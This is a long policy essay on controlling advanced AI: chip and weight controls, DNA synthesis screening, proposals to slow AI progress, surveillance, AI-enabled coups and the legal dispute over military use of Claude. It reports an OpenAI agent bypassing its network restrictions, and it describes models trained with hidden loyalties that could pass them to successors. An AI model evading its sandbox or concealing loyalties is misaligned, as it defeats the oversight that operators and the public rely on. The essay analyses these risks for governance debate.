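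They do not think that companies can keep out the most capable states. Blocking every route for spies could take years, and American companies would lose many of their researchers, because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of them. Their proposal therefore accepts that rival governments may steal models and relies on those governments to keep the models from terrorists. Rapid progress strains weight security more than other controls, because a thief then gains a larger advantage from a single file.

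Rules on open release would apply before a developer publishes a model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing models as capable as an expert virologist, but no such ban exists. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the largest models, including open-weight ones, but does not prohibit publishing them.

It would be hard to decide when a model has crossed the virologist line. Open-weight models may already have crossed it if the measure is a written test, but they might not have if the measure is practical help in the laboratory. Governments would have to agree on both a measure and a limit, and on the rapid path they might still be negotiating when someone publishes the model. On the slow path they would have time to agree, but training an equally capable model would keep getting cheaper, so the ban would have to cover more developers over time.

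### Chips and laboratory machines

Chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium. They are physical, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and most of them sit in large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control them in a similar way. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's buyer, and owners would report any resale or move. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips' locations matched the records, and would supervise the disposal of old chips.

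The chips could also help limit smuggling. A chip can time signals from several known places to calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to show what country it is in. Makers could program it to shut down in the wrong country, or to stop working unless the supplier regularly renews its permission. Many of these functions need only a software update, but others would arrive as owners replaced their chips, so this control would take several years to take full effect. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

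Their case for controlling chips rests on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its score on standard tests, which they say has held over fifteen orders of magnitude. But a close correlation over so wide a range still leaves room for large differences in the computing power that similar models need. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 with roughly one-eleventh as much, and a reduction of that size may be all that a follower needs.

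In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept chip controls as a "modest intervention" and say reasonable people can disagree about how strict they should be. They think the controls do much less to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because open-weight models and paid access to closed ones leave a gap of a few months at most. An embargo can limit how many copies of a model a country runs and how soon it trains the next one, but a terrorist group needs only one copy of a model that somebody else has trained.

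Slow progress weakens chip controls more than fast progress does. If the dangerous level of AI stays the same, better algorithms make it possible to reach that level with fewer and older chips. If the frontier keeps rising because companies use more computing power, the countries with the chips stay ahead. An efficiency breakthrough would be the exception, since it could make a whole stock of older chips dangerous at once.

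Governments can change chip export rules faster than they can change treaties, but a later change may reverse an earlier one. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department published a rule that covered exports of AI chips to most of the world. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The machines that make biological products have received less attention, but this is changing. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes a rule that the US Treasury proposed on 26 October 2026. It would bar Americans from certain deals with foreign companies that develop biomanufacturing equipment, sequencing machines, laboratory robots or the infrastructure for remote laboratories ("cloud labs"). The public can comment until 7 December.

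This rule addresses competition between states by regulating investment. It could slow a rival country's biotechnology industry, but it would not affect a customer who books time in an automated laboratory or a small laboratory that buys ordinary equipment domestically. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* mentions one small laboratory in California that held infectious agents and laboratory mice without a licence or safety oversight. Equipment rules have to name types of machine, so they work reasonably well while machines change slowly. Rapid progress in robotics would produce general-purpose machines that can do bench work and many harmless jobs, and regulators could hardly list them without covering much of industry.

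### DNA screening from proposal to force

Companies that make DNA to order are among the few points where digital knowledge has to become physical material. They can screen orders by comparing each one with known dangerous sequences, checking the customer, and refusing or reporting anything suspicious. The first screening software appeared in the mid-2000s, and its use was voluntary. The US health department issued the first comprehensive federal screening guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

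Rules with consequences took much longer. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, gave research agencies 180 days to require that the scientists they fund buy only from suppliers that screen. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives 26 April 2025 as the date when suppliers' duties would begin. Nine days after that date, a new president's executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. The replacement came 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

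| Date | Step | Months since the framework | Four-month diffusion lags elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2024 | The White House publishes the framework | 0 | 0 |
| 26 April 2025 | Suppliers' duties should begin | 12 | 3 |
| 5 May 2025 | An executive order sends the framework back | 12 | 3 |
| Early August 2025 | The replacement is due | 15 | 4 |
| 5 November 2026 | The White House publishes the replacement | 30 | 7 to 8 |
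| October 2027 | The replacement is in full force | 41 to 42 | 10 |

Open-weight developers could catch up with the frontier about ten times between the first version of the rule and its full enforcement, or seven times if they trail it by six months. If Epoch AI's index rises by 15 points a year, it would gain about 50 points in that time, twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It would gain about 17 points at 5 a year, and more than 100 at 30 a year.

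These figures exaggerate how badly the rule has fallen behind. However good AI advice becomes, a dangerous virus still has to be made from physical DNA, so a screening rule does not go out of date with each new model. The main effect of the delay was that suppliers had no settled duty for 30 months. Even the status of the old framework was unclear. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" it in 2025, but Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, still warned companies in October 2026 that they had to meet its next deadline.

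That deadline concerned the one part of screening that AI can make obsolete. From 13 October, suppliers would have to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. As AI tools get better at designing toxins, matching orders against a list will catch fewer dangerous orders. Ram notes that 11 days before the deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply the new standard. Three weeks after the deadline, the White House replaced the framework.

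The new policy is stronger in most ways. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes the older rule as checking stretches of 200. NTI reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal research money for up to five years.

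All this depends on federal money, so privately funded laboratories and companies can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. A later president can also change the policy again. The White House has to review it only every four years, which is twelve times the diffusion lag, though NIST could update the list more often if Congress funds the work.

Congress could extend the screening duty to all gene synthesis providers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would have the Commerce Department impose this requirement. The House has its own version. NTI hopes that the next Congress will pass a combined bill early in 2027 and give the department a year to write the rules, so a universal American requirement is unlikely to begin before 2028. The proposal has unusually broad support for this field.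 The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, and the large American synthesis companies want it because they now compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks.

Screening DNA orders also depends on other countries. By ChinaTalk's figures, about 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio a target of getting more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers by 2030. If that target is worldwide, it can't be met without Chinese providers, though some of them may already screen. Monrad and colleagues also want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and want policies to leave it unclear which providers are weakest. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening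 at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them. She points to parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see their three controls, on chips, weights and access, as a continuation of the old policy of keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. They argue that governments can deter each other, because any country that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage the project. Terrorists are harder to deter, so governments have to deny them the means to attack. Rival powers share that interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States paid to help secure Russian uranium and chemical weapons. None of the controls has to be perfect, since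 one may stop what another misses.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that many organisations already know how to build capable AI, and some publish their code, data and methods. Like Toner, they expect falling costs to make controls ever harsher. They also argue that criminals would ignore licences, while the restrictions would leave a few companies in control. A flaw in one widely used model would then expose everyone who relied on it, much as computer worms once spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. If the controls failed, for instance through a leak, society would have to rely on other defences it had neglected.

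They would rather focus on resilience: early warning, better defences, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of AI failures, and more expertise in government. They call most of these policies "no regret" because they help whether AI advances slowly or quickly. Their 2026 essay adds the example of software that finds security flaws automatically. This software has been far better than people at the task for years, and anyone can download it, but it became mainly a defensive tool because defenders had better access to their own systems. They also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and presidents later removed those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

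Biology fits this history less well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whatever protects against existing bioterrorism will also protect against AI-assisted bioterrorism. This is true of each attempt, but those defences would face more attempts if AI enabled more people to try. Vaccines also take much longer to reach people than software repairs, which a bank can make in days. Defenders have no clear advantage in hacking either, since attacks have been built from Firefox's own security fixes.

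Resilience is also slow to build because it needs hospitals, power companies, local governments and many agencies to act. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is bad at this sort of work, and they suspect that restrictions on AI companies attract politicians partly because a president can impose them alone. The three and a half years spent on one rule for DNA orders, which hardly anyone opposes, support their description of the government but not their hope that it will do better.

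The two sides agree more about biology than their general arguments suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues use DNA screening as a model for controls on AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor list better screening as a way to build resilience. Both want governments to control dangerous materials, but they disagree about restricting the AI itself.

On the slow path, Narayanan and Kapoor have a much stronger argument. Governments have years to strengthen defences, while restrictions on AI lose their value as more developers reach the same level. On the rapid path, Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing at first, because only a few companies are far ahead and need guarding, and vaccines and secure power grids cannot be ready in months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation might be necessary against a superintelligence, and they recommend open releases only when combined with being ready to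 change course. But a leak is also more damaging on the rapid path, so restrictions are useful only if governments use the time they gain to build defences.

At the lag measured in 2026, restrictions gain a few months, which is useful but far too short for most of the defences in question. The argument for resilience holds even if AI is not a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a technology isn't normal just because its effects arrive gradually at first. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up.

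### Slowing AI as a control

A government or company could also try to change the pace of AI progress itself. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

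Hendrycks and colleagues had already rejected a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armies want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. Neither side could check whether the other had stopped, so each would suspect secret work and carry on. They add that a treaty would not hold without the threat of force.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, want to solve the verification problem first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. Governments could build it without agreeing on when to use it. A worldwide halt would follow and might last for decades. The proposal partly answers Hendrycks and colleagues,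 whose plans for tracking chips and inspecting data centres would provide much of what the Off Switch needs, but it does not answer the point about force.

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by their risks. They rate the risk of misuse, including by terrorists, as low under a halt, a secretive national project, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They rate it as high only under today's light regulation. They therefore prefer a halt mainly because of the danger of war and of losing control of AI, and much less because it would keep weapons from terrorists. The ratings are their own judgements, not based on measurements.

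They also see a problem with the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Each project would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing its models but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt it, and few security systems can be adjusted that precisely.

A partial pause could let open-weight developers catch up, a drawback that its supporters rarely discuss. Open-weight developers are four to six months behind, so if only the leading closed companies stopped for six months, anyone could download AI about as good as the best by the end of the pause. Defenders would have six more months to prepare for the next level of capability but would lose their advantage at the current one. The drawback would be smaller if open-weight developers learn mainly from the leaders' models, because they would then slow down too.

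So far, the clearest slowdowns have come from companies reacting to their own accidents. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training and other work with its most capable models after an agent bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI could make these decisions quickly because it didn't have to negotiate with anyone. But they were temporary or limited to one model, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 have since become available to testers.

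The American government has taken a different approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It sets no limit on the pace of development, and no court can enforce it. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

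Four days earlier, Washington had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to Beijing and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither is an agreement to slow AI development. ChinaTalk suggests that the two governments start with DNA screening, because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and costs AI developers almost nothing. Each country would also protect itself by screening, even if it doubted the other would keep its word.

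## Police, surveillance and the need for obedient people

Inspections, customer checks and export rules restrain people a government does not trust. A much older limit on a government's own power is that other people have to exercise it. No ruler can watch a city or clear a square of protesters alone, and the people who do this work can refuse, desert, or leak what they know to a rival or a journalist.

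Software can already do much of the surveillance, but using force will require people until robots are good enough to replace them. History suggests that the people who use force matter more when a government's survival is at stake.

### When soldiers and police refused

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 of the country's 16.4 million people. It also had more than 150,000 informers. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where about 8,000 police officers, soldiers and militiamen stood ready. The leadership in East Berlin sent no clear order to use force, and the local commanders held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The government already knew a great deal about its opponents, so better information would hardly have saved it.

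Iran's monarchy fell in February 1979, on the day the army declared itself neutral. In August 1991, the Soviet officials who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev gave up within three days, after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Soldiers' refusal to obey does not always stop a government from using force. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the troops went in under other officers. Bahrain's monarchy put down the protests of 2011 with police recruited partly abroad and with Saudi-led reinforcements. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad lost many soldiers to desertion from 2011 on, but he kept the units tied to him by sect, and Iran and Russia helped him. When most of his army stopped fighting in late 2024, he fell in less than two weeks.

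A ruler needs enough loyal people, and many rulers have looked for them among foreigners, minorities or well-paid guards, who have less in common with the crowd. Robots would take this strategy much further, because they have no ties to the crowd at all.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compares 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%, which the book attributes partly to soldiers and police being more willing to change sides when a crowd is large and peaceful. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 coup attempts, of which about half failed. Neither data set measures how often soldiers' or police officers' refusal to obey decided the outcome. Soldiers also abandon rulers who already seem likely to fall, so defections can result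 from a ruler's defeat as well as cause it.

Coups must also be kept secret. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 1% chance of giving it away. If those chances are independent, the plot has about a 37% chance of staying secret, compared with about 90% for a plot of ten people. Anything that lets a plotter do without the other 90 therefore makes the plot less likely to be exposed before soldiers have to choose sides.

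### How AI could make a coup easier

The most developed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute. Filan (2025) interviews Davidson about it in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, beginning with how people stage coups without AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* names three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely.

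- **Systems loyal to one leader.** A head of state, or the head of a company, could have AI systems built to obey him personally. Soldiers and officials are supposed to follow the law and a chain of command, and some of them will object if he ignores both. A machine will object only if somebody designed it to.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve its users. If the model later helps to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Armies and ministries that thought they were buying a neutral product would then all depend on the same person.
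- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have AI for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design that is far better than anyone else's, including that of the officials whose job is to stop them.

AI could enable several kinds of takeover. According to a summary of *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), plotters might subvert an existing army, a private group might build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on their office. The last may not look like a coup at any single moment.

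Whether AI systems are made loyal to one leader depends least on the pace of progress. Armies and police forces replace their equipment over decades, and a ruler could set each new system to take his orders however slowly the technology improves. Slow progress only delays when such systems can use force reliably. Pace affects hidden loyalties mainly through testing, because auditors have less time to examine each model when the next is only months away. A hidden loyalty also requires a model capable enough to act on a secret aim without revealing it.

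Exclusive access to advanced AI depends most on how fast AI improves. With the early 2026 lag between the best AI and downloadable models, a group planning a coup would have about half a year before everyone else could get similar AI, and its opponents would have tools almost as good for uncovering the plot. If a company's unreleased AI does most of the company's research, the gap could become much wider, and few outsiders would know its size. The summary of Wiblin's interview lists automated AI research and the speed of improvement among the risk factors.

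Seizing power with machines instead of people is also risky for the plotter, because nobody is left to check the machines. If the AI has aims of its own, or if its developer has secretly made it loyal to someone else, he may find out only after he has dismissed the guards who could have switched it off. This might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups have often not been careful.

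### What surveillance software does already

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 9,267 instances of unrest there between 2014 and 2020, drawn from GDELT, a database built from news reports, with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. Local unrest led local governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

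The researchers also found that the companies gain from this demand and innovate more. According to MIT News, the software quells dissent, and spending on it raises the country's capacity to innovate, which produces better software. On the slow path, where funding for AI may dry up, government purchases for political control could keep this branch of the technology advancing.

The result should be treated with some caution. News reports are a poor record of protest in a censored country, so part of the fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. Contracts are better evidence of what officials bought than of how they used it. The same governments were also buying high-resolution cameras, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from AI. China also already had a large and obedient police force to act on what the cameras recorded, and a government without one might get much less from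 the same software.

The study also suggests how surveillance can weaken the soldiers' veto without replacing any soldiers. If the police can identify organisers after the first small protest, a crowd of 70,000 may never gather, so no commander would have to decide whether to fire on it.

Other governments use similar tools under tighter legal limits. London's Metropolitan Police reported that live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a list of wanted people, led to 962 arrests from about three million scanned faces in the year to September 2025. Ten alerts were false. Officers had to be nearby to make each arrest, so the software replaced thousands of hours of watching but almost none of the physical work. Since February 2025, the EU has banned most police use of this live identification in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and serious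 criminals.

In October 2025, the EU began recording the faces and fingerprints of most short-stay visitors at its borders. In April 2025, the US immigration enforcement agency ICE hired the software company Palantir, for $30 million, to build a system for choosing whom to deport and following each case. These systems have lawful purposes, but each also creates a store of data that a later government could use for something else. Governments often justify collecting such data by citing terrorism, which makes the collection hard to oppose.

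Domestic intelligence used to be limited by human attention. The Stasi's ratio of one officer to 180 people would require almost 1.9 million officers in a country of 340 million. Much of the Stasi's work was reading, listening and filing, which language models now do cheaply. Personal data is also easier to get. Amodei (2026) points out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, he writes, but powerful AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

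Anthropic sells AI to the government, so he has a financial interest in his claims about what AI can do. But the legal point does not depend on those claims. A rule that was tolerable when nobody had time to read the records has a different effect once software reads all of them.

### Robots that use force

Security forces in democracies have used machines to apply force for some time, with a person at the controls. In 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. San Francisco's governing board voted in late 2022 to let its police use robots in a similar way, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018.

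In all three cases the important change was distance. A pilot at a screen does not face a neighbour or worry about a thrown stone, so he may find an order easier to obey. Remote control therefore weakens part of the restraint that comes from needing people to obey, long before robots become autonomous, but it does not reduce the number of people who know what the order was.

Armies have gone further than police in using robots. Ukraine uses ground robots mostly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, but some carry guns or explosives. In July 2025 its 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had captured a Russian position and its soldiers using only drones and ground robots. Policing a city street is harder than taking a trench, because an officer has to tell rioters from bystanders and subdue people without killing them. A ruler willing to kill bystanders, like an unscrupulous armed group,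 can use much less capable machines.

General-purpose robots are still far from being able to do either job, since arresting someone who resists is much harder than the factory work they now do slowly. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

### The dispute over Claude

That sentence comes from a quarrel that has become the main test of who sets limits on a government's use of AI. The facts are unusually well documented because two courts examined them. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of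 War, asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

Progress in AI weakens Anthropic's case for one of its two limits and strengthens its case for the other. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mostly because they were not reliable enough, though he also said they needed oversight that does not exist yet. He accepted that they might prove critical for national defence and offered to work on them with the department. Better AI would remove the concern about reliability but not the one about oversight. It strengthens his objection to mass domestic surveillance, which he opposed in principle and argued was legal only because the law had not caught up.

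The department argued that a supplier should not decide how it lawfully uses AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over it. The argument is a serious one, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, so it is odd for a company to decide which lawful orders the armed forces may carry out.

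Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes neither side of that argument. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he writes that Congress has failed to pass privacy laws, leaving Americans reliant on "the whims of private companies". He thinks closed-door contract talks are the wrong place to decide how far the military may watch citizens. The "all lawful uses" standard is safe only if the law already forbids the uses people fear.

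Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to lift the restrictions. He threatened either to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

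The designation rested on two statutes, and the cases under them had different outcomes. In California, the judge ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum describing Claude as a black box that might contain backdoors. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see the department's requests, and cannot alter a model or shut it down once the department has it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The judge added that the department is free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge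 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three appeal judges upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain. The second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work as intended, and requires no bad motive. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the central step in the reasoning was Judge Gregory Katsas's holding that deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, although he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and Business Today's *DC appeals court Pentagon blacklist against AI startup Anthropic. What it means?* reports that she saw no legitimate concern that Anthropic would create a real security risk.

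The two courts' accounts of the technology are consistent, although they appear to conflict. Anthropic has no control over a model after delivery, as the California judge found, and its limits on military use were only contract terms. But Anthropic trains the model before delivery, and a refusal trained into it works without anyone at the company watching. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention experienced this on a small scale in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a suitable model.

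On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

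A company's refusal, like a general's, achieves little if others are ready to step in. Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's refusal by itself kept very little from the government. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's own model, Mythos.

### Can machines, maintainers or courts take over the soldier's role?

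One reply to the fear of robot police is that people still have to charge, repair and load the robots, and those people can refuse, just as officers can. Suppose a city replaces 5,000 street officers with the same number of robots, and one technician can keep ten running. The ruler then depends on 500 technicians, each of whom can disable ten robots, so a single refusal does more damage than an officer's would. But 500 people are easier to vet, watch and pay well than 5,000, and they work in a depot, out of sight of the crowd. The reply is strong if progress is slow, but weakens as machines learn to maintain other machines.

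A second reply is that developers can build refusal into AI systems. Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to adopt rules against helping anyone seize power and to let outsiders check models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to require military AI to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. Such a safeguard could be stronger than human conscience. If a tenth of 5,000 officers refuse an order, the other 4,500 can probably still carry it out, but if every robot runs the same model and that model refuses, no robot will carry out the order.

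The same uniformity makes the safeguard fragile. Retraining the model once removes the refusal everywhere, and the owner of an open-weight model needs nobody's permission to do it. The machine also has to recognise an unlawful order, which is easy when the order is to commit a massacre and hard when an elected leader is stretching his powers a little at a time. A rule against unlawful orders would not have settled the dispute over Claude, which was about uses that may well be legal.

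American law currently discourages companies from training their models to refuse tasks. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, any such refusal can count as manipulation, at least if the Defense Department regards the task as necessary. Seventeen former national security officials, from Republican and Democratic administrations, asked the full court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The department could answer that an army can't plan around software that may decline an order in the middle of a battle. A law from Congress that applied to every supplier would address both complaints, because no company would be imposing its own opinion and the army would know in advance what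 its machines would refuse.

Employees of AI companies are another possible check. Fortune (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that in February more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits on military use of its Gemini models. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in support of Anthropic. As governments come to need fewer police, they depend more on engineers, who can resign, protest or talk to the press. But there are far fewer engineers than soldiers, and a company that had automated its research would no longer need them, so this check would be lost along with the others.

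Courts and legislatures also resist, but slowly. The California ruling came six months after the orders it struck down, and the appeal in Washington was still open after almost nine. Judges are also more cautious about intervening in a crisis. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply during an active conflict. A ruler who seized power with AI would presumably claim an emergency.

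### Which cooperation ends first

The pace of AI and robotics progress affects the order in which a ruler can stop relying on each group of people, and how much time everyone else has to notice.

| Whose cooperation a ruler needs | Slow path | Rapid path |
|---|---|---|
| Watchers and analysts | Fewer each year, wherever a government can pay for the software | Hardly any |
| Police and soldiers | Still many, but better directed | Far fewer once robots can patrol and arrest |
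| Technicians | More than before | Many at first, then fewer as machines maintain machines |
| AI developers | Easy to replace, because many companies have similar models | Hard to replace at first, because few companies lead, and less necessary once AI does the research |
| Judges and legislators | Have years to write rules, if they want to | Rule on systems that newer ones have already replaced |

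If progress is slow, surveillance can grow for years while governments still need people to use force. Soldiers can still refuse orders, but they may face that choice less often because the police can stop more protests before they grow. The tools also become cheap enough for poorer governments, which may buy them abroad. People have time to object and pass laws, but also to get used to being watched. The EU has used that time to restrict live facial recognition, while the US Congress has left the purchase of personal data largely unregulated.

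On the rapid path, both dependencies could end within a few years of each other. At 30 points a year on Epoch AI's index, AI would advance about 22 points during nine months of litigation, more than the distance between GPT-4 and o3. At 5 points a year, it would advance about 4. Police forces would still have to buy the robots and factories would have to build them, which is probably the longest delay in the sequence. Nobody can equip a police force with tens of thousands of machines without the public and its representatives finding out.

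If software stays well ahead of robots, as in autumn 2026, a government can know almost everything about its people and still depend on officers who live among them. East Germany was in roughly that position in 1989, when its commanders held back from using force against protesters in Leipzig. Whether another such government falls depends a good deal on how it recruits its officers, and on whether it has learned to break up a movement before they have to choose whether to use force.

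## When one state or company gets far ahead

Machines that reduce a ruler's need for soldiers at home could also reduce it abroad. A country that had them well before its rivals might defeat those rivals, or threaten them so credibly that it never had to fight. On the slow path, rivals would probably catch up before the leader had built much with its technology. On the rapid path, a lead of months could become a military advantage if AI sped up weapons research and robots mass-produced the weapons.

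### Weapons research at ten times the speed

Several nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and destroy, so that they could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine that AI makes research on undersea detection ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, detection would already be 50 years ahead of what planners would have expected by the end of that submarine's service life.

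Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, offer this as an illustration and avoid forecasts. They report very few measurements of AI's effect on science, and the opinions they collect differ widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that AI could slow science down, because researchers who get good predictions from a wrong theory may keep using it longer.

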